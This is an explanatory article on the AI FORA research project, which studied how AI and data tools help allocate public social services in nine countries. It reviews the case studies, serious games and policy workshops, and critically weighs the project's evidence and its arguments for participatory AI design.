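# AI FORA: Petra Ahrweiler's project on AI in the allocation of public social services

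## What is AI FORA, and what problem does it study?

AI FORA, short for "Artificial Intelligence for Assessment", was an international research project on how governments decide who receives public services, and on the part artificial intelligence (AI) plays and should play in those decisions. The sociologist Petra Ahrweiler led it from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz in Germany, and the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, supported it from 2021 to 2024. Research teams studied services in nine countries, including unemployment support, asylum, subsidised food and care for the elderly. They also asked officials, social workers and people who depend on the services to propose better rules, and tried out proposals in games and computer simulations. The results appear in two open-access volumes. Volume I, Ahrweiler's *Participatory Artificial Intelligence in Public Social Services*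 (2025), covers the case studies. Volume II, Ahrweiler and Gilbert's *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services* (2026), covers the models and policy workshops. Ahrweiler's novel *Angels and Other Cows* (2024) introduces the subject to general readers.

### History, funding and partners

The project grew out of a nine-month planning grant, which Mainz University's *New Research Project* announced in 2019. The planning stage began with broad questions about what follows from the spread of AI systems that assess human behaviour and how society reacts. An early plan, Mainz University's *Research Design*, turned these into a study of Germany, Estonia, the United States, China and India. The simulations in that plan were meant to explore whether using AI to assess people would gradually change a society's values. In Volume II, Ahrweiler and Gilbert give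 them the more practical purpose of reproducing the current rules for allocating a service and testing replacements before any real applicant is affected.

AI FORA's main grant was about €1.5 million, according to Mainz University's *How could artificial intelligence be used globally to increase fairness*, and the work ran for three and a half years until December 2024. The grant came from a programme that paired technical scientists with social scientists. Volkswagen Foundation's *AI & Society* gives the programme's total funding as €35.9 million, for 48 planning grants and workshops and 21 multi-year projects, so AI FORA received roughly 4 percent of it. Ahrweiler's group in Mainz, the TISSS Lab (for technology and innovation sociology and social simulation), received a further €36,000 to coordinate the project's communication with the public, according to Mainz University's *Can AI technologies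 help create social justice?* (2024).

The Mainz group coordinated the project and ran the German case study. Nigel Gilbert's group at the University of Surrey contributed expertise in modelling societies by computer, and two German partners, the University of Augsburg and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, contributed expertise in computer science. Teams from the University of Girona (Spain), the University of Tartu (Estonia), the University of Madras and the Indian Institute of Information Technology Kottayam (India), the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science (China), and Arizona State University (United States) covered their own countries. The University of Augsburg's *AI FORA* page lists these five countries and Germany as the six case studies. Hassan Bashiri (Iran), Emmanuel Ejim-Eze (Nigeria) and Oleksandr Khyzhniak (Ukraine) joined later and worked without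 project funding.

### Why these nine countries

In the opening chapter of Volume I, Ahrweiler, the psychologist Jennifer Abe and the social scientist Martin Neumann explain how the project team chose its countries. The team wanted welfare systems from cultures as different from each other as possible. It relied mainly on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which draws on the World Values Survey, a long-running poll in over 100 countries. The map scores each country on two scales. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values, which put personal freedom first. The team picked countries from different clusters on the map and checked the choice against the cultural dimensions of the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede, such as how readily people accept unequal power.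 It also looked for differences in digitisation, form of government and size. A planned Mexican study fell through, which left Latin America without a case.

This is a sensible way to find variety in practice, but the nine cases cannot isolate culture as its cause. The map's scores are national averages, and Ahrweiler, Abe and Neumann warn against the "ecological fallacy" of reading an individual's values off a country's score. The teams also studied different services. The Estonian case concerns job counselling and the German one asylum, so a difference between their rules may come from the task or the law that governs it, and have little to do with national culture.

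### Social assessment

The project's central term is *social assessment*, the process of deciding who qualifies for a public service. Suppose a town has 40 kindergarten places and 60 applications. Officials could rank the children by whether both parents work, by household income, or by date of application. Each rule would leave 20 children without a place, but which children miss out would depend on the rule. Putting working parents first protects jobs, while putting poor households first favours children who may have fewer chances elsewhere. Officials cannot settle this choice by calculation, because it depends on what the town thinks kindergartens are for. Ahrweiler, Abe and Neumann describe the general problem as a paradox, because social services exist to reduce inequality, yet officials must discriminate between applicants to hand them out.

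Governments use AI for two different tasks in allocating social services. One is checking *present eligibility*, such as whether an applicant for unemployment benefit has lost a job and met the other conditions. Records usually show this, and an applicant who receives a wrong answer can produce a document to correct it. The other is *prediction* of how likely a person is to need a service later or to commit fraud. Nobody can check such a forecast on the day of the decision. An eligibility check ends in a grant or a refusal, whereas a forecast of need might lead to an offer of training, and a high fraud score might lead to an investigation.

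Forecasts about individuals are sometimes wrong, and better data may reduce the errors but will rarely eliminate them. Suppose that 80 out of every 100 people with a certain profile stay unemployed for a year. The forecast "this person will stay unemployed" is then wrong for 20 of them, and nothing in the profile shows which 20. Ahrweiler, Abe and Neumann conclude that statistical correlations are a shaky justification for intervening early in one person's life. How much this matters depends on the intervention. An unfounded fraud investigation can leave a family without its income, whereas an unnecessary training course takes up some of a jobseeker's time.

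The forecasts are also not always good. The same chapter recounts a test by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) of American software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime within two years. The software used 137 facts about each offender. People with no experience of criminal justice saw only seven, yet the test found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The result does not carry over directly to welfare, but it undercuts the assumption that a computer with more data must predict better than a person.

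### The argument for local and participatory AI

The project's case for a different kind of AI starts from the premise that public money is limited, so somebody has to choose among applicants. This clearly describes kindergarten places, but it fits asylum less well. Asylum has no fixed number of places, and a person who meets the legal conditions has a right to protection however many others apply. Legislators make the choice earlier, when they write those conditions.

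Choosing who receives social services requires a view of who deserves help. In the preface to Volume I, Ahrweiler lists distinctions that assessment systems have to draw, including needy or not needy, deserving or undeserving, and even desirable or undesirable. A payslip can show whether a household's income falls below a threshold, but where to set the threshold is a value judgment, and so is whether a parent who quit a job deserves less help than one whose employer closed.

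The next step in the argument is that such views differ between societies and change over time. The evidence for this is uneven. As examples, Mainz University says that caste influences the distribution of benefits in India and that a "good citizenship" score determines access to services in China. The Chinese example deserves caution because the opening chapter of Volume I makes a similar claim about China's Social Credit System without citing a source, and the project's own Chinese case study covers a different system, an AI that allocates care to elderly people in a Shanghai district.

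There is also some evidence of agreement. Ahrweiler, Abe and Neumann describe a survey by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) on what makes it fair to use a piece of information in judging someone. Eight considerations explained people's answers:

- whether the information is reliable
- whether it is relevant to the case
- whether it is private
- whether the person could have chosen otherwise
- whether it has a causal link to the behaviour in question
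- whether its use could trap the person in a vicious circle
- whether its use would put a minority at a disadvantage
- whether it merely reflects membership of a group

Respondents with different backgrounds and values shared these considerations, although they did not find all of them clearly important. So people may disagree about who should get a kindergarten place but still agree on much about how to decide.

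A machine-learning system finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. If the kindergarten officials quietly favoured families with local surnames, a system that learns from their decisions will tend to favour those families too, perhaps through a stand-in such as the street address. It will also keep applying the standards of the period its data came from, even after public opinion has changed. Bias can also enter when developers choose which facts to record and how much weight to give each one, or when a caseworker treats a probability as a certainty because a computer produced it. A program that applies a written income rule does not learn from past decisions, so it does not inherit their bias, though the rule itself may be unfair.

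From this Ahrweiler concludes, in the words of Mainz University, that a "single, standardized AI system" for the whole world is not enough, and that everyone with a stake, including vulnerable groups, should help design the alternatives. Her opening chapter draws here on the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan's idea of "society in the loop". Engineers often keep a "human in the loop", a person who supervises a machine and can correct it. Rahwan extends this role to the whole public, which must decide how to trade values against each other and who bears the burdens.

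The project put this idea into practice with agent-based models and serious games. An *agent-based model* is a computer simulation in which individual actors follow stated rules step by step and the researcher observes the overall result. In a model of the kindergarten case, sixty simulated families would apply, simulated officials would rank them, and the researcher would see who ended up without a place and how that changed under another rule. A *serious game* is a structured role-play for research or learning. In AI FORA's games, players assess fictional applicants whose stories come from real life, argue about the outcome and then rewrite the criteria. Ahrweiler and Gilbert describe a seven-step strategy for passing rules back and forth between the games and the models, so that players can see how their preferences would affect a larger population.

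### May participants set the rules?

This argument concludes that the people affected should help set the rules, but the fact that fairness norms differ is not enough to support that conclusion. A description of what people believe cannot alone justify a claim about what should be done. If most of a town's residents believe that newcomers deserve less, their belief does not make it fair to rank newcomers lower.

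AI FORA had an ethics group, the "Ethical Observatory", which was to reflect on the values behind the research and on how it treated participants. Its practical concerns included informed consent and the different precautions needed when working with refugees and with the unemployed. In the ethics chapter of Volume I, Gerhard Kruip, Elisabeth Späth and Albert Sabater reject moral relativism, the view that no norm holds for everyone. They write that all the project's partners share the norms of non-discrimination and fairness, and that local context shapes how people apply them.

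They turn to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas to connect the shared norms with local variety. In his "discourse ethics", a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion without exclusion or coercion, and could accept its likely consequences for everyone's interests. Habermas argues that anyone who disputes these conditions already relies on them, because arguing means seeking agreement through reasons rather than force.

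This test is much stricter than a vote. A majority in the kindergarten town could pass a rule that puts long-settled families first, but the rule would fail Habermas's test if newcomers could not reasonably accept it. The project cannot fully meet this test either, because no workshop includes everyone a rule affects. Kruip, Späth and Sabater concede that real discussions only approximate the ideal and that their results can be wrong.

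They also give a more modest reason for participation, which seems easier to defend. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for cases in which people are wronged as sources of knowledge. An official may disbelieve an asylum seeker out of prejudice, or an applicant may lack the shared concepts to explain what has happened to them. People with such experiences know things about an assessment system that its designers do not. The project's meetings with vulnerable groups, called "Safe Spaces", were one attempt to hear them. This is a reason to listen to participants, but not to give them authority over the final rule. In a democracy, that authority normally belongs to elected legislators.

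Law further limits the choice. Ahrweiler, Abe and Neumann mention a Dutch court ruling that stopped the use of a system for detecting welfare fraud because its handling of personal data violated the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. Local support for catching fraud would not have made the system lawful. Similarly, where anti-discrimination law forbids distinctions by ethnic origin, a workshop cannot make them lawful by agreeing on them. These limits vary by country, and only Germany, Spain, Estonia and Ukraine among the nine countries are parties to the European Convention.

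Participants in the project first propose new criteria. According to Ahrweiler and Gilbert, policy workshops at the end of the process then discuss which changes are legally and politically feasible, so a group could spend its time refining a rule that a court would strike down. Setting out the legal limits at the start would avoid this. Participants could still debate the question that divides the kindergarten town, whether to favor working parents or poor households, since both preferences may be lawful.

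## How do nine countries decide who gets public services, and what part does AI play?

The nine case studies fill chapters 4 to 12 of Volume I. In the book's summary, Ahrweiler writes that many countries already use AI, "or at least data analytics methods", to assess applicants. Catalonia, Estonia and Germany have software that learned from past examples, but Iran ranks households by applying a formula to linked government records, and the Indian state of Tamil Nadu mainly checks people's identity. The Iranian and Indian case studies both call these systems AI. The Ukrainian study is about what AI might do in future.

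### Catalonia: local social services

Social workers in Catalonia can score a person's needs on a form called the SSM-Cat, the Catalan version of the Self-Sufficiency Matrix. It covers 13 areas of life and puts very different problems on a common scale. The form involves no AI, because a social worker chooses the scores.

The Catalan chapter of Volume I, by Albert Sabater and colleagues, describes software that public bodies in the region use or are developing. The clearest example of AI is Barcelona's DPR system, which learned from 300,000 interviews by the city's social services. It processes a social worker's notes, sorts the problem and the request into categories, and suggests help that the city can offer. The Catalan employment service uses AI to estimate a jobseeker's chances of finding work. Gavius, in Gavà, only guides residents through applications for benefits, and Sumar, in Girona,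 only retrieves and displays records, without any AI.

Sabater and colleagues held two discussions, in May 2022 and May 2023, but did not test these tools. The first brought 15 people to the abbey of Montserrat: seven social workers and service providers, three policymakers, two AI specialists and three social scientists. The second brought together 24 academics from around the world and 10 local practitioners and policymakers. Companies that sell the software were invited to both but did not come. Organisations for migrants and workers took part, but the head counts have no category for people who receive help.

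Social workers hoped AI would take over paperwork and leave them more time with clients, but they also worried it would replace personal contact. Other participants raised concerns about biased data, privacy and people without internet access. One social scientist warned against mistaking correlation for cause. Suppose people who frequently move house also tend to lose their jobs. If debt causes both, helping them stay in their homes will do little to keep them in work.

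Sabater and colleagues argue that Spanish social services often adopt AI out of a "fear of missing out" when they see other agencies using it. This is plausible, but two discussions cannot establish it. A better test would be to compare agencies that bought AI software with similar ones that did not, and to ask each when and why it made its choice.

### Estonia: support for jobseekers

The Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund pays unemployment benefits and helps people find work. One automated system checks whether an applicant qualifies for benefits. Another, OTT (from the Estonian for "decision support"), estimates how much help a jobseeker will need. It calculates how likely the person is to find a job within 180 days, and how likely they are to become unemployed again within the same length of time.

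OTT uses 45 indicators, including five years of employment history, education, computer skills and the number of suitable vacancies nearby. Since 2022 it has combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The fund retrains the model every quarter and updates the scores every night. The aim is to use counsellors' time better. An ordinary employment consultant has 220 to 250 clients and spends about 25 minutes on each, while case managers, who take the harder cases, have 100 to 120 clients and about 45 minutes for each.

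Triin Vihalemm and colleagues studied OTT about a year after it reached all the fund's offices in October 2020. They held nine interviews with staff who used it, including two office managers, and four more with senior managers and developers. Counsellors could ignore the scores and mostly did. One called OTT "a duty to give feedback", because the fund required staff to rate its predictions. Counsellors did not understand how OTT calculated the scores and could not add what they had learned about a client's health or motivation. Office managers were more positive, because a list of clients ranked by risk helped them share out difficult cases.

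The fund reports that 93 percent of its specialists consider the scores accurate. This figure measures agreement with the scores, not their accuracy. Counsellors rate each score between the 35th and 65th day of unemployment, but the prediction covers 180 days, so in many cases nobody knows at that point whether it was right.

Vihalemm and colleagues say OTT spreads work more fairly and frees more time for clients who face long unemployment. They did not interview any jobseekers or study the quality and fairness of the service. They propose automating simple administrative steps for people with good digital skills and leaving complicated cases to counsellors. The fund planned to use OTT scores to help determine whether a client's first consultation takes place in person, by phone, by video or through an online self-service page. Counsellors could then no longer simply ignore a score, so its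 accuracy would matter more.

### Germany: asylum

More than half of asylum applicants in Germany have no passport or other document to support their account of where they come from. The asylum authority, the BAMF, therefore uses a dialect-recognition system called DIAS. An applicant describes a picture over the phone, and the software estimates which dialect or language they are speaking. The BAMF keeps the result on file, and its officers can use it when they question the applicant about their reasons for fleeing. If doubts remain, they can ask a human expert for a separate language analysis. DIAS has covered Arabic since 2017 and added Farsi, Dari and Pashto in 2022.

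The error rate is substantial. According to German government figures cited by Elisabeth Späth, the recognition rate for Arabic dialects was about 80 percent from 2017 to 2020 and up to 85 percent after retraining in 2021. The newer models reached 73 percent for Farsi and Dari and 78 percent for Pashto. Between 2020 and 2022, DIAS results did not support the applicant's account in 21 to 24 percent of cases.

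If 1,000 Arabic speakers all told the truth about their origin, the software would misidentify the dialects of about 150 of them at a recognition rate of 85 percent. Some of these errors would do no harm, because the wrong dialect might still fit the right country. The others would look like false statements to an officer. The government's figures do not show how many of the unsupported accounts were false, so a mismatch is weak evidence that someone lied.

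Späth held a workshop in July 2022 to learn how applicants experience assessment. The participants were ten refugees from Syria, Afghanistan and Iran and eight people who support refugees, most of them volunteers. She asked which criteria they thought had counted. Thirteen of the 18 named country of origin, and 12 named religion, including all eight supporters but only four of the refugees. The BAMF's list of data treats religion as voluntary information. Participants wanted religion to play no role and wanted individual circumstances, such as war and political persecution, to count for more.

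Späth concludes that DIAS may strengthen an existing tendency to judge people by their country rather than their own story. Participants felt that country of origin dominated, which supports her claim that the tendency exists, but she does not report how DIAS affected any of their cases. She also recruited refugees through their supporters and chose mostly people who spoke good German, so applicants without such help had little chance of taking part. In five earlier interviews, people from welfare organisations and churches told her that AI played no role in their daily work and complained that some offices still relied on fax machines.

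### Iran: cash subsidies

For decades Iran kept the prices of fuel and basic goods low, which helped the rich most because they bought more. In late 2010 the government began to raise these prices and pay households cash instead. It had planned to exclude the richest 30 percent, but many families understated their incomes, so at first it paid the same amount to everyone who registered.

The Iranian Welfare Database, begun in 2014, links records from the police, tax office, land registry, central bank and pension funds, among others, and holds 221 data fields. According to Hassan Bashiri, the welfare ministry uses it to sort households into ten income groups, or *deciles*. The inputs include family size, occupation, the value of cars and housing, and the number of trips abroad. Since 2022, each person in the three poorest deciles has received 4 million rials a month (about $8), and each person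 in the next six has received 3 million. People in the richest decile receive nothing.

Bashiri calls this AI, and a government regulation bars human intervention in the decision. The method he describes is linear regression, which gives each fact a weight and adds up the results. The calculation is old and simple, but the state can now collect a great deal of information about each family and act on the result automatically. The ministry has also used the database for other purposes, including finding 300,000 wealthy households with no tax records.

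A ranking error changes what a family receives only if it moves the family across one of two boundaries. A family placed in the sixth decile instead of the fifth loses nothing, but a family of four wrongly moved from the ninth to the tenth loses 12 million rials a month. Households can contest their classification, but Bashiri does not report how many do so or how many succeed.

His main evidence of public support is an online questionnaire with 420 respondents, of whom 87 percent accepted the use of AI and 79 percent trusted it. He shared the link through social networks, so the sample doesn't represent Iranians as a whole or the poor among them. Two of the three answers offered on the acceptance question also began with "I find it acceptable".

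The effects on the economy are also unclear. Bashiri estimates savings of 36,000 billion rials, about $76 million, over five years, but this is only the amount the state did not pay, and some of the excluded families may have needed the money. He concludes that the plan did not reduce poverty, and blames inflation, sanctions and the falling currency. He also finds that income inequality grew between 2017 and 2021, using what should be a 2 percent sample of the database. Two percent of Iran's 85 million people would be 1.7 million records, but Bashiri reports 1,048,576. That is the maximum number of rows in an Excel worksheet, so the file may have lost part of the sample.

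### Tamil Nadu: food rations

India's Public Distribution System supplies free or subsidised food to about 800 million people through local "Fair Price Shops". In Tamil Nadu each household has a Family Card, and the type of card determines what the household can get. The poorest households have top-priority cards, while some better-off ones have cards that entitle them only to sugar or to no food. Nearly all beneficiaries have linked their card to Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity number. At the shop an electronic reader checks the card and the customer's fingerprint. This prevents duplicate and fake claims, but it does not predict anything about the customer.

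Sumathi Srinivasalu and colleagues surveyed 2,020 households in randomly chosen villages. On average, households received 22 kilograms of rice a month and estimated that rations saved them 880 rupees, compared with monthly food spending of 3,914 rupees. Theirs is the largest survey among the five main cases, and it supports the modest conclusion that the ration system relieves household budgets.

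Indian law gives the Scheduled Castes, groups at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy, preferential access to public benefits. But according to the chapter, that hierarchy often still prevails in the shops, where attendants tell members of dominant communities first when goods arrive and give them better produce. Srinivasalu and colleagues call this "cultural resistance", meaning the resistance of local custom to the official rules. Much of their evidence comes from a February 2023 workshop with 18 women from the Scheduled Castes and seven participants from another disadvantaged group, so it shows that such treatment occurs but not how often.

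Better software would have trouble detecting unequal treatment at the shop, because if two families each collect 22 kilograms of rice, the records look the same even if one family waited longer and got worse grain. The fingerprint readers also fail to recognise labourers whose skin has worn down from manual work. Homeless people can get a card, but they have nowhere to store or cook the food, and some trade it for ready meals.

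### Nigeria, Ukraine, Shanghai and Peoria

Nigeria's National Cash Transfer programme, launched in 2016, first relied on communities to identify poor households. To reach the urban poor during the COVID-19 pandemic, officials turned to poverty maps based on satellite images. Emmanuel Ejim-Eze, who interviewed experts and held focus groups with them, finds that the maps improved targeting and recommends also using AI in later stages of the programme.

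Oleksandr Khyzhniak and Jesús Siqueiros García examine how AI could help assess Ukraine's system for reintegrating veterans of the war with Russia. This is a possible use of AI, whereas the Estonian and German studies cover software already in operation.

Wu Qi and Li Hui study a "virtual nursing home" in Shanghai, which organises care for elderly people in the community. The assessment here is about which care a person should receive.

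The American case is about mental health services. Margaret Hinrichs and colleagues examine the adoption of AI across the United States and in Peoria, Illinois.

### Why the systems differ

Much of the variety comes from the tasks. The five main systems produce different kinds of results, and mistakes have different consequences:

| System | Result | Who acts on it | Possible harm from an error |
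|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona's DPR | Suggested response | Social worker | Unsuitable help |
| Estonia's OTT | Chances of finding work and of losing it again | Counsellor or office manager | Too little support |
| Germany's DIAS | Probable dialect | Asylum officer | Suspicion of a truthful applicant |
| Iran's household ranking | Income decile | Automated payment system | Loss of monthly cash |
| Tamil Nadu's card check | Match or no match | Shop attendant | Delayed or missed ration |

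The data available to each country explains much of the remaining differences between them. Estonia can predict employment from individual work histories because its registers hold them. Germany analyses speech because so many applicants lack papers. Nigeria has not published detailed data from its last census, held in 2006, so satellite images are attractive. Iran tried to rank families by income in 2010 but could not until it had linked its records.

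Money and staffing also affect these decisions. Iran became keener to exclude high earners as its currency lost value. Germany planned its identification tools after the number of asylum applications in 2015 overwhelmed the BAMF, which had too few trained staff. The same law can also lead to different outcomes depending on how it is administered. Späth cites research by Gerald Schneider and Lisa Riedel (2017) on what they call Germany's "asylum lottery", in which the share of successful applications varies strongly between the federal states.

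Law and values are hard to separate in Germany's treatment of refugees. Refugees in Späth's workshop said that Germany treated Ukrainians better because it saw them as closer in culture, religion and appearance. The difference also had a direct legal cause. In 2022 the European Union applied its Temporary Protection Directive for the first time since adopting it in 2001, which spared Ukrainians the asylum procedure and gave them quick access to work. But the directive does not explain why governments used it for Ukrainians and had not used it for Syrians in 2015, and the refugees may be right about the reason.

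Caste in Tamil Nadu is the clearest case of values shaping who gets what. India's law and the customs of its ration shops contradict each other, so the case does not show a single Indian view of fairness.

### What the cases can show about culture

Ahrweiler concludes from the nine studies that standards of fairness depend on context, vary across the world and keep changing. The claim about context has good support, because each service needs its own criteria, and local knowledge, such as the problem of worn fingerprints, is hard to obtain from a distance.

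The claim that fairness varies between *cultures* has much weaker support. To show it, researchers would have to ask similar groups in several countries the same question, such as whether a poor single man or a slightly less poor family should get the last grant. The case studies did not do this, and their participants ranged from social workers in Catalonia to ration recipients in India and social media users in Iran.

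Where the chapters do use national culture to predict behaviour, the predictions match the findings poorly. Bashiri takes Iran's scores on Hofstede's cultural dimensions to suggest that people might resist rapid technological change, but his respondents overwhelmingly accepted AI. Vihalemm and colleagues describe Estonia as unusually enthusiastic about digital technology, yet the counsellors they interviewed hardly used OTT. These counsellors cared about their profession's idea of good work, which included listening to clients and winning their trust. Social workers in Catalonia expressed much the same concern.

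Most of the studies gathered their evidence within a year or two, which is too short to observe a change in a society's values. Iran's rules changed considerably between 2010 and 2022, but better data and a weaker currency can explain that without any change in what Iranians consider fair.

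## How did the project involve people in redesigning these systems?

AI FORA held meetings at monasteries, ran a role-playing game, helped employment staff design better software and discussed its findings with policymakers. Participants ranged from refugees to statisticians, and how much they could change varied between events.

### Safe Spaces

The Safe Spaces were meetings at Benedictine monasteries, where vulnerable groups could discuss social assessment with officials, researchers and developers. The term comes from the feminist and LGBT movements of the 1960s, which created places where people could meet without facing violence or harassment.

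In Volume I, Ahrweiler and colleagues explain why they chose monasteries over more obvious venues. A university may intimidate people with little formal education, and a company's offices may put off people with low incomes. A public agency would be the worst choice, because that is where people fall through the social safety net. Monasteries had no part in the decisions under discussion, and local people knew and trusted them. The monasteries also had experience helping the poor and mediating conflicts.

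The project team had feared that non-religious participants would find the monastery setting too religious, but concluded from a feedback questionnaire that the fear was unfounded. The team does not say how many people answered, and a questionnaire handed out after a meeting misses anyone who stayed away because of the venue.

A quiet place also does not remove differences in power between the guests. Ahrweiler and colleagues cite research in which members of one group saw another invited group as threatening, superior or corrupt. An unemployed person may hesitate to criticise a benefits office while its manager is at the same table. The project's methods for such situations include role-play, small-group discussions and "non-violent communication", a technique for resolving conflicts without accusations.

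It is hard to tell how many vulnerable people came, because the head count from Montserrat has no category for them. Ahrweiler and colleagues write that the venues worked for the Spanish, German, Chinese, Indian and Ukrainian studies, but they give no attendance figures. They also give no example of a proposal from a monastery reaching the developers of a system in use. Software companies stayed away from the Catalan meetings, where they could have heard proposals directly.

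### The Estonian game

In October 2024, 18 master's students in Tartu spent four hours playing a game in which they acted out appointments at an unemployment office. Martha Bicket of the University of Surrey developed the game, and Maris Männiste and colleagues describe it in Volume II. Fifteen students played clients and three played counsellors. Each client was a young jobseeker, a person with serious health problems, or a person with several dependants. The researchers chose these profiles because OTT, the Estonian fund's decision-support tool, ignores such difficulties or struggles to assess them.

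The students stood in for jobseekers and staff. None had used the fund's services, and all had volunteered through a course on AI and social justice, so they already knew the common criticisms of automated decisions. Männiste and colleagues recommend involving real service users and frontline workers in future games.

In each round, the counsellors interviewed the clients and a researcher calculated a score from the answers. Clients received a written description of what would happen next, but not the score itself. They played the first round without knowing the rules. The researchers then revealed the rules, and the whole group had to agree on any changes to them. It could choose up to two changes from a list of four for the second round, and as many as it liked for the third.

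The original ruleset gave one point for each year of work experience, three for fluent Estonian, one for each additional language and three for a driving licence. Education added one, three or five points. A total below 10 was "red", the weakest category, a total between 10 and 20 was "yellow", and anything higher was "green".

The four possible changes were:

- scoring experience in bands, with lower thresholds for the colours
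- taking off three points for each dependant
- taking off half a point for each month since the last job
- taking off up to 10 points for poor health

A made-up example shows how much the choice of rules matters. The client has worked for 1.5 years, speaks fluent Estonian, has a master's degree but no driving licence, supports one dependant and has been out of work for six months.

| | Original rules | With experience bands | With dependants and time out of work as well |
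|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Estonian | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Driving licence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Education | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One dependant | not counted | not counted | −3 |
| Six months without work | not counted | not counted | −3 |
| **Total** | **9.5** | **9** | **3** |
| **Result** | **Red** | **Yellow** | **Red** |

The client's total falls from 9.5 to 9, but the result improves from red to yellow because the new bands come with lower thresholds, and yellow now starts just above 5. Counting the same client's dependant and months without work then moves the result back to red. The revised rules also assign no colour to a total of exactly 5 or 10.

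Health caused a different problem because counsellors had to score it themselves, from 0 to −10. Männiste and colleagues report that identical profiles could therefore get very different results. If the constructed client had 9 points, a counsellor who took off one point for a bad back would leave the result at yellow, while one who took off five would turn it red. The real OTT avoids this inconsistency because data protection rules require it to leave health out, but it then misses a major reason why some people cannot find work.

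The main finding was that as the group added variables, students playing clients paid more attention to their character's needs and less to whether the system shared out help fairly. Detailed assessment may generally have this effect, but the design of the game could also have produced it. Each client's result depended only on that client's own total, so no client lost when another gained. The students had also spent longer with their characters by the third round. Giving the counsellors five training places to share among the 15 clients would have forced the group to compare one person's need with another's.

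The students had ideas that went beyond the list, but the game gave them no way to try these out. They suggested a questionnaire in which each answer determines the next question, and they wanted counsellors to be able to add facts that came up in conversation. They also preferred matching people's skills to particular jobs over rating their general employability. Some warned that if the rules were fully public, people with good digital skills might learn to trick the system.

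### Explaining OTT to its users

*Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate one-day workshop in Tartu on *explainable AI*, meaning systems that show people the reasons for their results. Two employment consultants and three case managers who use OTT designed new screens for the tool on paper. All five were women from the same department of the fund, with three to five years in their jobs.

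The participants began by describing a typical working day and listing where things went wrong. They then split into two groups. Both chose the same problem, which was that users do not know how to interpret what OTT shows them. One participant would not use its predictions in a meeting because being unable to explain them "won't make a good impression on my client".

In both designs, clicking on a factor opens a short text that explains its effect and suggests what to do about it. For a client who lives in the countryside without a driving licence, the text might explain that few workplaces are within reach and suggest getting a licence. The counsellor could copy this suggestion into the client's action plan with one click. Participants wanted text because their software already showed them too many charts.

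These explanations would help a counsellor understand a score, but the suggestions may again be based on correlation rather than cause. People without a licence may find work less often because of low income or poor health. In the rural example, the advice still makes sense because the counsellor can see that the client has no way to get to work.

The participants were not very worried about fairness. They could ignore OTT's predictions, and they trusted its developers. Clients might have seen this differently, but none attended. Weitz and colleagues recommend including them in future. The researchers planned to ask OTT's developers whether the new explanations were feasible. They do not report that the fund adopted any of the designs.

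### What policymakers advised

The Catalan team's policy advice comes from the same two meetings as its case study. In Volume II, Albert Sabater and colleagues say that participants wanted regular audits of AI systems and predictions that take account of local conditions, and wanted affected communities to help oversee both. Social workers also examined scoring methods that technical experts and academics had proposed. Their review exposed blind spots and led to the idea of setting clear rules but giving frontline staff the right to override them in exceptional cases.

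The organisers took care to make technical ideas understandable. They explained biased data as a statistical problem and as a cause of unequal services, and compared it to a library that stocks books about only some neighbourhoods. These explanations allowed people without technical training to question a model's design.

In Germany, ten people met in Mainz in July 2024, including regional and federal policymakers, representatives of refugee councils and academic experts on migration. They drew a map of the asylum system, from arrival to economic independence or citizenship, and judged its stages by fairness, efficiency and data quality. They proposed an AI guide to tell refugees about procedures and put them in touch with organisations that could help. They also saw uses for AI in translation and in speeding up the recognition of foreign qualifications.

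These proposals would use AI to help refugees deal with the state, unlike DIAS, the dialect-recognition system that the state uses to check them. Participants warned against using technology merely to "optimize an unfair system". They also raised the unequal outcomes between federal states, which a translation tool would not change. Elisabeth Späth and colleagues argue that involving frontline administrators is essential because they would have to operate any new system. However, their description of the participants mentions no asylum officers.

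The Estonian workshop in December 2024 brought together eight experts from bodies such as the national statistics office, the Social Insurance Board, the Health Board and the city of Tartu. OTT was the main example, but Avo Trumm and colleagues do not list the Unemployment Insurance Fund among the institutions. The experts saw poor data as the biggest obstacle, because public bodies classify the same things differently and have limited access to each other's records. In line with the Estonian case study, they favoured automating only simple decisions, such as traffic fines and birth grants.

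The American team held its workshop at a simulation conference in 2024, with about 30 participants. The invited practitioners worked in areas such as border security, defence and science policy, so the event had little to do with mental health services in Peoria. David Wurster and colleagues call their method a "Trojan horse". They argue that policymakers who help to build a model are more likely to act on its results. Participants also heard about a well-designed transport model in Colombia that made little progress, partly because the local authorities were not much involved. The Colombian case fits this argument, but Wurster and colleagues do not describe a policy that changed because officials had helped with a model.

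None of the four accounts reports a new rule or a change to a system in use. Trumm and colleagues think it reasonable to expect some influence from the Estonian workshop because its participants worked for important institutions. Volume II came out more than a year after the workshop but reports no actual influence from it.

### Does taking part give people power?

Consultation can make a system look legitimate without giving the people consulted any power over it. Ahrweiler and colleagues call this "participation washing" and draw on Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022), who note that colonizers often justified their projects by claiming that local people had taken part. Similarly, an agency could ignore what refugees said and still advertise its software as developed with them.

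Ahrweiler and colleagues say that AI FORA included organisations that could make changes. Public authorities and technology producers were to join the design work, and the project would then take the results to governments through policy workshops. They expected "concrete changes in policy and technology" to follow.

The evidence so far does not support this. The project reports no resulting changes to the systems, and some of the organisations best placed to make them were missing from the meetings. The researchers also kept control of the Estonian game, because they wrote the list of changes the students could choose from. After the workshop on explanations, one employee said she would probably use OTT more, although the tool had not changed. She may now use it better, but her greater acceptance does not make its predictions fairer.

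The argument that participation is a source of knowledge has better support. Staff identified a practical obstacle to using OTT, and the students showed how a health score could treat identical people differently.

Sabater and colleagues suggest that affected groups could have a veto over the criteria used to judge them. This would give the groups power, but someone would have to decide who speaks for each one, and a small panel could then block a rule that an elected parliament had passed. A more modest option would be to let officials keep making the decisions but require agencies to publish a reasoned reply to every objection, so that none could be quietly ignored.

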